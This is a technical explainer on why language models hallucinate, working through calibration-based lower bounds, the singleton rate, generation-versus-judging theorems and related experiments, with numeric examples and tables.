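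In a real model, two statements rarely have exactly the same probability. Kalai and Vempala therefore group statements of similar probability, with each group covering roughly the same share of the model's output. The theorem holds for any number of groups.

### Sparse truths that look like falsehoods

One of the two assumptions that connect the missing mass to errors is that truths are sparse, meaning that there are at least e^s false statements for every true one. With a million falsehoods per fact, s is about 13.8. The assumption is natural for citations, because there are far more plausible combinations of authors, title and journal than published articles.

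Kalai and Vempala also require a condition they call regularity. They treat the world as a random draw, so many different worlds could have produced the same training data. Given those data, every unseen statement must have the same chance of being true and the same expected frequency in the source. Some unseen facts may be much more common than others, as long as the training data can't be used to tell which ones. For example, the condition holds if facts are chosen at random and then assigned widely different frequencies in random order.

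### From missing facts to false statements

The proof bounds how much of the missing mass calibration can move from unseen statements to seen ones. A perfectly calibrated model gives each statement the average source probability of its group. This averaging moves probability from unseen statements to seen ones only within groups that contain both, and it usually moves very little. In a group of 999 unseen statements and one seen one, for example, the unseen statements lose at most a thousandth of their probability. In a group made up mostly of seen statements, the unseen ones could lose a larger share, but under regularity no single unseen statement is expected to have much probability. The expected loss over all groups is at most |O|/|U|, which is no more than e^−s. A calibrated model must therefore put about the whole missing mass on unseen statements.

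If the model isn't perfectly calibrated, the total probability it assigns to the unseen statements can fall below the calibrated total by at most Mis(g,p), because the two totals can't differ by more than that distance for any set of statements.

The training data determine the model's probabilities, and given those data, every unseen statement has the same chance of being true, which is at most e^−s. The expected probability that the model puts on true unseen statements is therefore at most e^−s, whether it spreads its probability over a billion unseen statements or puts it all on one. A lucky model might generate only true ones, but in expectation the rest of the probability it puts on unseen statements goes to false ones.

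These two losses are at most 2e^−s on average. To turn an average into a guarantee, the proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Let δ be the total probability of failure that one is willing to accept. Two thirds of it goes to this step, and the last third to the error of the Good-Turing estimate. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

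$$g(H)\;\ge\;\text{singleton rate}-\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

where g(H) is the hallucination rate, the share of generated documents that contain a false factoid.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose there are a million training documents, a singleton rate of 0.20, a miscalibration of 0.02 and a million falsehoods for every fact. With δ = 0.01, the third term is 3 × 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0003 and the last is about 0.0062. The hallucination rate is then at least

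$$0.20-0.02-0.0003-0.0062\approx 0.17$$

At least roughly one in six generated documents is false. The 99% is a probability over draws of the world and the training data, not over individual replies. Changing one number at a time shows which ones affect the result.

| Change to the example | Hallucination rate is at least |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 |
| 10,000 documents | 0.12 |
| 10,000 falsehoods per fact | 0.14 |
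| 1,000 falsehoods per fact | no guarantee |
| Miscalibration of 0.20 | no guarantee |
| Singleton rate of 0.02 | no guarantee |

With web-sized training data and very sparse facts, the singleton rate and the miscalibration are practically the only terms left in the bound. The row for 1,000 falsehoods mostly reflects a crude step in the proof. In that row, the two losses that sparsity controls are at most 0.002 on average, but using Markov's inequality to get 99% certainty raises the limit on them to 0.30. Birthdays have the same problem, with only 364 false dates for each true one. Kalai and colleagues later proved a bound that suits birthdays better and also covers prompts and abstentions.

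### How much higher could the floor be?

The lower bound on the hallucination rate can't be much higher without further assumptions about the world. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that memorizes every fact in its training data. It generates an unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate and otherwise repeats a memorized fact, choosing uniformly in each case. Only the unseen statements can be hallucinations, so its hallucination rate can't exceed the singleton rate. With a million documents, its miscalibration is below 0.0074 at least 99% of the time. With the example's other numbers unchanged, its hallucination rate is therefore between about 0.19 and 0.20.

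This would be a useless language model, since it mentions the caretaker's birthday as often as Einstein's. It serves only to show that the lower bound can't be raised significantly. The model makes no errors on facts it saw once. Its false statements concern facts it never saw, and the number of singletons only indicates how many unseen facts there are. The theorem doesn't require errors on once-seen facts, though a real model may well make those too.

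A calibrated model's error rate can also be higher than the singleton rate. For example, a model that gives all statements the same probability is perfectly calibrated, but when falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one, almost everything it generates is false.

### Lunches, sums and book titles

The bound also applies to each type of fact separately, though the last two terms then make it slightly weaker, so it can suggest which hallucinations to expect. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that occurs only once, about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes should be fictional.

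The theorem makes no prediction about arithmetic, because the rules determine whether a sum is correct even if nobody has written it down. Miao and Kearns (2025) make the same exception in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* for sums and for questions about how often a letter occurs in a word. Models do make mistakes on these tasks, but researchers often class them as reasoning errors, which a better architecture or training method could remove without loss of calibration.

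Facts that appear many times in the training data don't count toward the singleton rate, so they don't raise the floor. Models also recall them better in practice. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts occur in a pretraining corpus with how often the model recalled them correctly, at six points during training. The model recalled frequent facts more accurately across languages, and this relationship appeared early and grew stronger. The result is compatible with the theorem but hardly tests it, because the study measured recall of particular facts in answer to questions, while the theorem concerns the share of falsehoods in unprompted text.

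The theorem should give almost no floor for references to books and articles, because few of them should be singletons. A published article usually appears many times on the web, in its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes, even if nobody ever cites it. The exceptions are articles that came out in the last day or so. Yet invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations of early chatbots, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for a filing that relied on nonexistent cases. In *When calibration goes awry*, the abstract of a 2024 talk, Kalai calls the low estimate for references interesting. It means that the theorem doesn't explain most of the best-known hallucinations of the time.

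Kalai and Vempala suspect that a model gets titles wrong, even ones it has seen repeatedly, because it must store too many kinds of information to keep every title. If so, looking references up in a database should help, even if the database is built entirely from the training data. Such a database wouldn't reduce errors about the lunches, because it can't supply facts that the training data lack.

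Summaries and translations are outside the bound for a similar reason. They can be checked against the source document, and there is no statistical reason for a model to add things that aren't in it.

### Which assumptions matter

The assumption that the training data are free of errors is harmless, since the theorem can be proved without it using extra notation. But the assumption relies on a narrow definition of truth. Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that a "fact" in this framework is a statement that occurs in the source. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The bound on hallucinations is therefore a bound on falsehoods only where the source covers practically every truth of the relevant type.

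Independent draws matter more, because without them the singleton rate no longer estimates the missing mass. Developers routinely break this independence by removing duplicates from training data, a practice that Miao and Kearns question for other reasons. If someone reduced the ten birthday documents to one per person, all five that remained would be singletons, and the estimated missing mass would rise from 0.30 to 1. Real deduplication mainly removes copied documents and leaves facts that different authors state in different words, so the distortion should be smaller, but the singleton rate of a deduplicated corpus is still not a reliable estimate of the missing mass.

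Kalai and Vempala limit each document to at most one fact, which keeps the notation simple. They concede that models might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts, in which case their bound would not apply. Facts can also overlap. For example, anyone who knows that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant on Tuesday also knows that she has eaten there.

Without sparsity, a model can often guess correctly. If the missing facts are which of two candidates each person voted for, there is one falsehood for every truth, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time. It still makes errors, but far fewer than you would expect from the missing mass, and the formula gives no guarantee.

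The bound depends most on the regularity assumption. A milder version of it allows the most likely unseen statement to be r times as likely to be true as the average one, and multiplies the third term of the bound by r. This works for small departures from regularity. For example, if the training data give the birthdays of half of all people, the other 364 dates for each of those people are certainly false. The dates for everyone else are then about twice as likely to be true as the average unseen date, so r is about 2. But if the training data contain clues that give some unseen statement an even chance of being true, and there are a million falsehoods per fact, then r is at least 500,000 and the third term is at least 150, which makes the bound useless.

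Science has many such clues. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, observe that under strict regularity no learning algorithm could make discoveries, because it would put practically no probability on unseen truths. They add a "frontier" of candidate statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If each candidate's probability of being true is between α and β, the expected ratio of true to false candidates that a model generates is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If that probability is 1/2 for every candidate, the expected ratio is one discovery per hallucination.

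The researchers tested this by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on thousands of known materials. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements occurred only once, from none to all, then asked the models for the exact formulas of materials added to a public database after the training snapshot. Both models identified more of the new materials as that share increased. A second task, which asked for single edits to DNA sequences, showed the same pattern. The materials result held even when every training set contained the same number of different combinations, so variety alone didn't explain it. On unseen materials from the same snapshot as the training data, hallucinations rose along with correct answers.

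So regularity fails in chemistry, and a model there can generate unseen truths at a useful rate. The experiment is a looser test of the singleton rate itself, because Uzunoglu and colleagues counted once-seen combinations of elements instead of once-seen facts. Their prompts also named the elements and the desired properties, which greatly narrowed the possible answers, and they marked any formula other than the recorded one as wrong, even if it met the requirements. A model can't generate unseen birthdays this way, because no date is more plausible than the rest.

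The bound depends heavily on the second half of regularity, equal expected frequencies. Without it, an unseen statement might have a high expected frequency and sit in a group full of seen statements, and averaging would then shift most of its probability to them. Allowing for this makes the third term n times larger, which raises it from 0.0003 to 300 in the worked example. Das and Srivastava avoid the growth with n by using a weaker condition they call innovation, but their bound divides the missing mass by one more than the maximum number of facts in the world. With a thousand facts, a missing mass of 0.20 would guarantee a hallucination rate of only about 0.0002. Their result still implies that a calibrated model must make some errors, but it gives only a weak lower limit on how many.

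Finally, the theorem applies only to calibrated models, and a low cross-entropy loss is not enough. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that outputs only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model, so it hallucinates in less than 1% of its output. Its loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is very little for a long text. But it is badly miscalibrated, since hardly any real documents consist of the word "yay", and further training would quickly correct this.

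## Why producing valid answers is harder than judging them

Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to arbitrary facts in text that a model generates without a prompt. It doesn't cover users' questions, the answer "I don't know", or mistakes not caused by missing facts, such as a miscounted letter. Kalai and colleagues cover all of these by comparing the task of generating a valid text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid. They prove that a model's error rate in generating text is at least about twice its rate of misjudging texts, unless there is a large gap, δ, between the total probability of likely texts in the model and in the training distribution. Learning theorists have studied for decades why classifiers make mistakes, and this result means that many of their explanations also apply to hallucination.

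### The judging task

A judge sees one text at a time and labels it "valid" or "error". Half of the texts come from the training distribution p, which by assumption contains no errors. The other half are plausible errors, all equally likely. "There are 2 D's in LADDER" might come up as a valid text, and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" as an error. If V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes, text x comes up with probability

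$$D(x)=\begin{cases}p(x)/2 & \text{if } x\in V\\[2pt] 1/(2|E|) & \text{if } x\in E\end{cases}$$

Any language model can be used to judge whether a text is valid, because it assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues label a text "valid" if the model's probability for it, p̂(x), is above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The definition of δ uses the same threshold. The misjudgment rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"), is the share of texts that get the wrong label.

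For example, suppose a source gives the birthdays of ten people equally often, but three of them are missing from a model's training text. There are ten true statements and 3,640 false ones, so the threshold is 1/3,640, or about 0.02747%. The model gives each of the seven birthdays in its training text a probability of 10% and spreads the other 30% evenly over all the possible dates for the remaining three people. Each of these 1,095 statements gets about 0.02740%, just below the threshold. Used as a judge, the model therefore accepts the seven birthdays from its training text and rejects everything else. Its only errors are the three true statements it rejects, which make up 15% of the test.

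Theorem 1 holds for any model and any training distribution without errors:

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

In the example, δ is zero because the model and the source both assign the seven known birthdays a total probability of 70%. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 0.30 − 10/3,640, or 29.7%. The actual rate is 29.9%, since the model guesses 30% of the time and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong.

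### Above and below the threshold

The proof treats the texts above the threshold (the set A) separately from the rest (the set B).

The misjudged texts in A are errors. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misjudgment rate.

In B, the misjudged texts are valid ones. They make up p(B)/2 of the test, so twice their contribution to the misjudgment rate is p(B). The model's total probability for B can be lower than p(B), but only by δ. At most |V|/|E| of that total can go to valid texts, because there are no more than |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors:

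$$\hat p(B\cap E)\;\ge\; p(B)-\delta-\frac{|V|}{|E|}$$

Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

The proof does not depend on the model being a neural network or predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors arise because training fits the model to the distribution of text, and that any other kind of model that fits it equally well would also make errors. Another possible explanation for hallucinations is that models write one word at a time, so a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with some date. Kalai and colleagues reply that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

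The converse of the theorem fails, because a model can judge answers well and still generate mostly errors. Suppose there are a million falsehoods for every fact, and a judge accepts all the facts and one in a thousand of the falsehoods. It misjudges only 0.05% of the test. But it accepts 1,000 falsehoods for every fact, so a model that draws evenly from everything the judge accepts generates falsehoods 99.9% of the time, even though the model's δ is zero. Judging is easier partly because half of the texts in the test are valid, whereas a generator has to find the few valid texts among a huge number of plausible errors.

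### Two models that never make errors

Some models make no errors at all, and Theorem 1 has to allow for them. If the error rate is zero, the theorem becomes

$$\delta\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}$$

An error-free model must therefore either be a good judge or have a large δ. A model that matched the training distribution exactly would have no errors and a δ of zero, so Kalai and colleagues go too far when they infer in their preprint that any model that never errs must have a large δ. Their inference does hold for a model whose training text lacks many facts, because the model can't be a good judge of those facts.

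One error-free model repeats randomly chosen training examples. In the birthday example, it would generate each of the seven known birthdays with a probability of one in seven. All of its output is above the threshold, but only 70% of the source is, so δ is 0.30, the same as the missing mass. The two are equal whenever plausible errors outnumber training examples, because a single appearance in the training text then lifts a statement above the threshold.

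Another error-free model answers "I don't know" to everything. Its δ is one minus the share of the training text that is this phrase. If the share is 5%, δ is 0.95. δ would be small only if nearly all the training text were "I don't know", and a base model trained on such text would rarely answer anything either.

The table compares these models with the one that guesses, assuming that "I don't know" is valid but never appears in the source.

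| Model | Misjudgment rate | δ | Guaranteed error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the three missing birthdays | 15% | 0 | 29.7% | 29.9% |
| Repeats its training text | 15% | 0.30 | none | 0% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | none | 0% |

The last two models avoid errors by being miscalibrated. Pretraining would not produce either of them, because both give some real text a probability of zero, which makes their cross-entropy loss infinite.

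Neither model says anything new, and Das and Srivastava prove that this is almost a requirement for a zero error rate in Kalai and Vempala's setting. If there are a million falsehoods for every fact, a model that gives any probability to an unseen statement has at least a 99.9999% chance of having a nonzero error rate, whether or not it is calibrated. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) reaches a related conclusion without using calibration. It considers a generator that receives more and more examples from an unknown "language", which here means a set of valid texts. Earlier work had shown that a generator can learn to produce only valid new texts. For a large class of generators that includes today's language models, doing so while also covering the full range of the language is as hard as identifying the language, which is often impossible. A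 model that repeats itself or always abstains avoids this difficulty by giving up most of that range.

### Questions and abstentions

Theorem 2 adds prompts, so each example is now a prompt with a response, and the judge receives a random prompt with either its real response or a random wrong one. The bound keeps its form, except that |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. The theorem assumes that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the prompts in the training text. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and expect higher error rates when the distributions differ, for instance if people ask a chatbot about obscure names more often than the training text mentions them.

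Theorem 3 applies this to arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of candidates and independent of the answers to other questions. The source gives the correct answer to question c with probability α_c and otherwise says "I don't know", which also counts as valid. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N, including abstentions. With a probability of at least 99%,

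$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. For birthdays, |E_c| is 364, so the second term is about 0.0055. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and a billion training examples, the third term is about 0.0050, and the error rate is at least 0.19 − δ. Smaller datasets give weaker guarantees.

| Training examples | Third term | Error rate is at least |
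|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.19 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 − δ |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 − δ |
| 10,000 | 0.903 | no guarantee |

The proof of Theorem 3 first shows that no judge can do better than a coin toss on unseen birthdays. If the training text never answers a question, the correct answer has no effect on the model, so we can treat it as drawn after training. Suppose the judge accepts 73 of the 365 dates for some person. It has an 80% chance of rejecting the true date, and on average it accepts 20% of the false dates. True and false dates each make up half of the test, so the expected misjudgment rate is (80% + 20%)/2 = 50%. The two percentages add up to 100% however many dates the judge accepts, so the expected rate is always 50%.

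The misjudgment rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates well. A judge may be lucky with one person's birthday, but luck averages out over many people because their birthdays are independent. This averaging replaces the crude step that made Kalai and Vempala's formula useless for birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that nearly attains the bound by memorizing every answer in its training text. On a question the text never answers, it outputs "I don't know" with probability 1 − α_c, as in the source, and otherwise picks one of the candidates at random. With the numbers above, its error rate is at most just under 0.20, and its δ would be zero at any threshold, not only the one in the theorem.

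This model also explains why developers can't remove the errors by adding abstentions to the training text. Suppose half the people asked for a village baker's birthday say they don't know, and the other half give the right date. A calibrated language model that has never seen the date will abstain half the time and make up a date the other half. Calibration requires it to abstain as often as the writers of the text did, and that rate depends on what the writers knew and has little to do with how often the model lacks the answer.

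Extra abstentions lower the error rate, but only by adding responses that make no claim. Suppose ten training examples each give a birthday, three of them singletons, and we add ten that say "I don't know" to other questions. The singleton rate falls from 0.30 to 0.15, but the model answers only half the time, and about 30% of its answers are still false. To do better, the abstentions would have to appear exactly where the model has gaps, and the people who wrote the text could not have known where those would be.

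### Errors from poor models

A model can also misjudge answers when its training text contains all the information it needs. Let opt(G) be the lowest misjudgment rate that any model in a family G can reach with any parameter settings and threshold. If opt(G) is high, Theorem 2 implies a high error rate for every model in G that has a small δ. But the theorem gives no useful bound for a question with only one wrong answer, because the ratio term is then at least 1.

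Theorem 4 covers such questions, provided that each has exactly one valid response and "I don't know" is not among the options. If every question has at least C choices,

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\mathrm{opt}(G)$$

The proof picks the judge's threshold at random between 0 and 1, so the chance of accepting a response equals the model's probability for it. The judge rejects the correct response as often as the model would generate a wrong one, which adds err/2 to the misjudgment rate. Wrongly accepted responses add at most err/(2(C − 1)), because the model's probability of error is divided among at least C − 1 wrong choices. At least one threshold must do at least as well as this average, and rearranging gives the theorem.

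This bound has no δ term, so a model can't avoid it by being miscalibrated. If the model must answer and only one answer is valid, its probability of error is the probability it puts on all other answers.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with trigram models. One prompt is "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind". The other is the same except that it begins with "He" and should continue with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the last two words, "out of", so it gives "her" the same probability after both prompts. If that probability is 80%, the model is wrong on 20% of the first prompts and 80% of the second, which averages to 50%, and any other split gives the same average. This matches the theorem, with C = 2 and opt(G) = 1/2. To use the pronoun, the model would have to look back eight words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are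 10³² possible sequences of that length, far too many to collect statistics on.

Letter counting is a more recent example. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with answers as high as 7. The correct answer is one, and any training corpus contains enough information about spelling to work it out. But these models receive the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted reliably. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, missing data can't explain V3's mistake. The unusual prompt may have contributed, since few people write about the number of Ds in a company's name.

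Some questions are too hard for any practical model. Suppose the prompt is an encrypted message, and the only correct answer is its decryption. The key determines the answer, but if the cipher is secure, no efficient judge can tell right decryptions from wrong ones much better than chance. With a million possible messages and a judge that misjudges at least 49.5% of the test, the model's error rate is at least about 99% minus δ. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", which is again valid, but its δ would then be large.

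Limited memory can turn even facts from the training text into a source of errors. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a judge that has seen every fact and only has to recognize them, so that anything else counts as false. They ask how many bits it must store per fact. When facts are rare among plausible statements, a judge that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of the falsehoods needs at least

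$$\log_2\frac1\varepsilon\ \text{ bits per fact}$$

With ten bits per fact, the judge accepts about one falsehood in a thousand. This is nearly the same judge as in the earlier example, where a model that drew evenly from everything the judge accepted was wrong 99.9% of the time. Each further bit per fact halves the number of falsehoods the judge accepts, and accepting none would take a great many bits per fact.

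Guo and Li prove that a judge with too little memory to store all the facts minimizes cross-entropy by giving high confidence to every fact and exactly the same confidence to some falsehoods, while firmly rejecting the rest. Forgetting some facts, or giving all of them middling confidence, would do worse. No confidence threshold can therefore separate the accepted falsehoods from the facts. Small transformers trained on random strings showed this tendency, as did larger pretrained models that Guo and Li fine-tuned on the ISBNs of real books. Their argument doesn't depend on generative calibration or on unseen facts, so it identifies a separate cause of hallucination. It assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is mostly true of ISBNs. Modern models have billions of parameters, but Guo and Li argue that only a small part of that capacity may be available for any one family of random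 facts, because learning grammar and reasoning reduces the training loss more.

### Why δ is weaker than full calibration

For birthdays, the threshold in the definition of δ is 1/364, or about 0.27%. A model's probabilities above that level can be badly wrong without affecting δ. Suppose a model always narrows a birthday down to two dates, one of them correct, and gives one date 90% and the other 10%. If the 90% date is right only half of the time, the model is badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.40 for its preferred answers. But both dates are above the threshold and together hold all of the model's probability and all of the source's, so δ is zero. The model does fail Kalai and Vempala's test of generative calibration. Changing the split to 50/50 would fix its calibration, but a randomly drawn answer would still be wrong half of the time.

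A weak condition is an advantage in a lower bound on errors because the bound then applies to more models. Every model that passes Kalai and Vempala's test has a δ of zero, so Theorem 1 covers all of those models and many others.

The single threshold limits where the theorem is useful. With prompts, the threshold depends on the question with the fewest wrong answers. If a set of questions contains even one true-or-false question, the threshold is 1, which no probability can exceed. δ is then zero for every model, and the ratio term is at least 1, so Theorem 2 guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only for groups of questions that all have many wrong answers, such as questions about birthdays. Even then, a small δ is no reason to trust the model's confidence in any particular answer.

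## Whether giving up calibration reduces errors

Most of the lower bounds above subtract the model's miscalibration, so they allow a miscalibrated model to make fewer errors than a calibrated one. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. But a miscalibrated model does not necessarily make fewer errors. Suppose two common facts, A and B, each make up 40% of a source, and rare facts missing from the training data make up the other 20%. Almost all unseen statements are false, and each model in the table divides the probability it gives them evenly among them.

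| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of unseen statements | Miscalibration | Floor on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The last three models are equally miscalibrated and have the same lower bound on errors. Only the model in the second row makes fewer errors than the calibrated one, because it moves probability from unseen statements to known facts.

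### Film facts in a bigram model

Miao and Kearns tested whether deliberate miscalibration reduces errors. They began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. The data were 20,000 film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Miao and Kearns varied how often each fact occurred, drew 5,000 training examples and had the model generate 5,000 statements. They counted any statement not among the 20,000 facts as a hallucination.

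As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 80%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 45%. Under Kalai and Vempala's bound, a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 80% should hallucinate at least roughly 80% of the time. But miscalibration also rose, and the bound allows a hallucination rate of 45% at that singleton rate if miscalibration is at least about 0.35, or somewhat less with the allowance for a small sample.

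Miscalibration rises because a bigram model fits the training counts rather than the source. If all 20,000 facts were equally common, 5,000 draws would give a singleton rate of about 78%, and the facts drawn would make up about 22% of the source. Yet at a singleton rate of 80%, about 55% of the model's statements were true, and almost all of these were probably repeats of training examples. The model therefore gave those examples more than twice the probability they had in the source.

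The singleton rate and miscalibration changed together in these runs, so the runs don't isolate the effect of miscalibration. To separate the two, Miao and Kearns kept the training data fixed but counted about 6% of the examples twice. This sharply increased miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The reduction was largest where the singleton rate was high.

A small invented case shows how this works. Suppose the training data contain two films by the same director, a comedy from 1994 and a drama from 2001, with different casts. The model sees only the director's name when it chooses a genre, so it picks the wrong one half the time. If the comedy counts twice, the model starts with the comedy's cast two thirds of the time and follows the director with "comedy" two thirds of the time. The share of correct statements is then

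$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^2+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2=\tfrac59$$

and the hallucination rate falls from 50% to 44%. With ten extra copies of the comedy, it falls to about 15%. Counting both films twice restores the original proportions and the original error rate. Miao and Kearns likewise found that miscalibration returned to its starting level as the repeated examples approached the full training set.

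The model hasn't learned anything new about either film, and it makes fewer errors mainly because it generates more statements about the comedy. With ten extra copies, correct statements about the drama make up less than 1% of its output, down from 25%. A user who asked about the drama would now get the wrong genre 11 times out of 12 instead of half the time. A lower hallucination rate in unprompted text may therefore not mean fewer errors when people ask questions.

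### Repetition in small neural networks

The February 2026 version of the paper adds fine-tuning experiments on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Each gives a person's name, date and place of birth, degree, university, job and employer. In T5-small, a Google language model with about 60 million parameters, repeating 5% of the examples late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. The singleton rate in that run was about 28%.

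GPT-2 models, an early family from OpenAI, responded differently. Late repetition increased their hallucination rate, early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%, and repeating examples both early and late brought no benefit. Kalai and Vempala's theorem can't explain the difference, because it includes neither the timing of the repetition nor the model's architecture. It only sets a minimum error rate for a given level of miscalibration, and the late repetition in GPT-2 evidently produced miscalibration that didn't reduce errors.

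Developers usually remove duplicates from pretraining data to limit memorization and help models generalize. Miao and Kearns nevertheless suggest putting selected duplicates back during post-training. Their evidence is still thin. The models were small, and the biographies have a fixed set of fields, unlike ordinary text, where writers can word a fact in many ways or leave it implicit. Repetition may also bias a model towards the repeated facts, as in the film example, or make it generalize less well.

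In an earlier version of the paper, Miao and Kearns tested a much larger model, Google's Gemini. They put more than 1,000 invented statements into its prompt and asked it to generate more. Hallucination increased as the singleton rate among the statements rose from 10% to 90%. When they drew the repetition counts from a bell curve, the singleton rate stayed between 70% and 90%, and they found no relationship between it and hallucination. The experiment supports a link between singletons and errors in a large model, but they did not vary miscalibration separately.

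### Innovation

Das and Srivastava (May 2026) offer a simpler account of when miscalibration helps. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it puts on statements outside its training data. In the notation of Kalai and Vempala's theorem, the innovation rate is g(U) and the hallucination rate is g(H).

The training data contain only facts, so every false statement is outside them. The probability that a model hallucinates, g(H), therefore can't exceed the probability that it generates a statement outside the training data, g(U). A model that only repeats its training data never hallucinates.

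The converse holds with high probability. Let K be the largest number of facts that the world could contain and |U| the number of unseen statements. Das and Srivastava keep the first half of the regularity assumption, which gives every unseen statement the same chance q of being true. The expected number of unseen facts is then |U|q. Since this can't be more than K,

$$q\le \frac{K}{|U|}$$

With a thousand facts and a billion unseen statements, q is at most one in a million. An unseen statement is therefore almost certainly false, so a model that gives any probability to unseen statements hallucinates at least occasionally.

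Calibration is one possible cause of a model's errors, because a calibrated model, unlike a miscalibrated one, must give some probability to the facts missing from its training data.

Das and Srivastava also prove two bounds on how often an innovating model hallucinates. On average, the true share of the model's unseen output is at most K/|U|, whatever the model's probabilities are. By Markov's inequality, that share exceeds K/(ε|U|) with probability at most ε. Therefore, with a probability of at least 1 − ε,

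$$g(H)\ge g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\varepsilon|U|}\right)$$

This formula gives no guarantee when ε is as small as K/|U|. For that case they consider the unseen statement to which the model gives the most probability. If its probability is at most g(U)/(K + 1), then even K true statements can't account for all of g(U), and at least g(U)/(K + 1) is left for false ones. If its probability is higher, the statement is still false with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, and its own share is enough. In both cases, with at least that probability,

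$$g(H)\ge\frac{g(U)}{K+1}$$

The table applies the bounds to a model with an innovation rate of 0.20, again with a thousand facts and a billion unseen statements.

| Certainty | Hallucination rate is at least | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.19998 | Markov |
| 99.99% | 0.198 | Markov |
| 99.999% | 0.18 | Markov |
| 99.9999% | 0.0002 | Largest unseen probability |

In the first row, which is the useful one for most purposes, practically all of the innovation is hallucination. Neither formula contains a term for miscalibration or for the size of the training set. More training data may lead a model to innovate less, but under these assumptions it doesn't make the remaining innovations more reliable.

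This explains the differences between the models at the start of the section. Moving probability from unseen statements to known facts lowers the innovation rate, and the error rate falls with it. Moving probability between known facts leaves the error rate unchanged, and moving it from known facts to unseen statements raises the error rate.

The innovation rate is also easier to measure than miscalibration, which requires estimating how often statements appear in the source. A developer can generate statements and check how many are in the training data. But for a large language model, an exact search would count almost any long reply as an innovation, even if it only rephrased a known fact. So Das and Srivastava also tried a version that counts a statement as new only if its meaning, as measured by a text-similarity model, is far enough from every training example.

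Das and Srivastava's experiments use n-gram models, which predict each word or item from the few before it. On Miao and Kearns's biographies, innovation and hallucination rates were exactly equal. Das and Srivastava concede that this was predictable, because the biographies have no structure that would let a model guess a new one correctly. They then trained models on 2,350 short customer reviews and asked a human judge and four language models whether the generated texts could be reviews. Innovation closely tracked hallucination for every judge. But a text counted as a hallucination in this test if it didn't pass for a review, so the test mostly measured whether the models wrote sensible text, not whether they stated facts correctly.

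The theory may also explain why a model with access to a database may still hallucinate. One can treat the database as an extension of the training data, but the model may generate statements found in neither. Das and Srivastava describe hallucination as a consequence of innovation without feedback on what is true. They suggest that a model with such feedback could continue to innovate and make fewer errors. A model can also decline to answer, which avoids an error without repeating a known fact.

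### Noise and repetition in larger models

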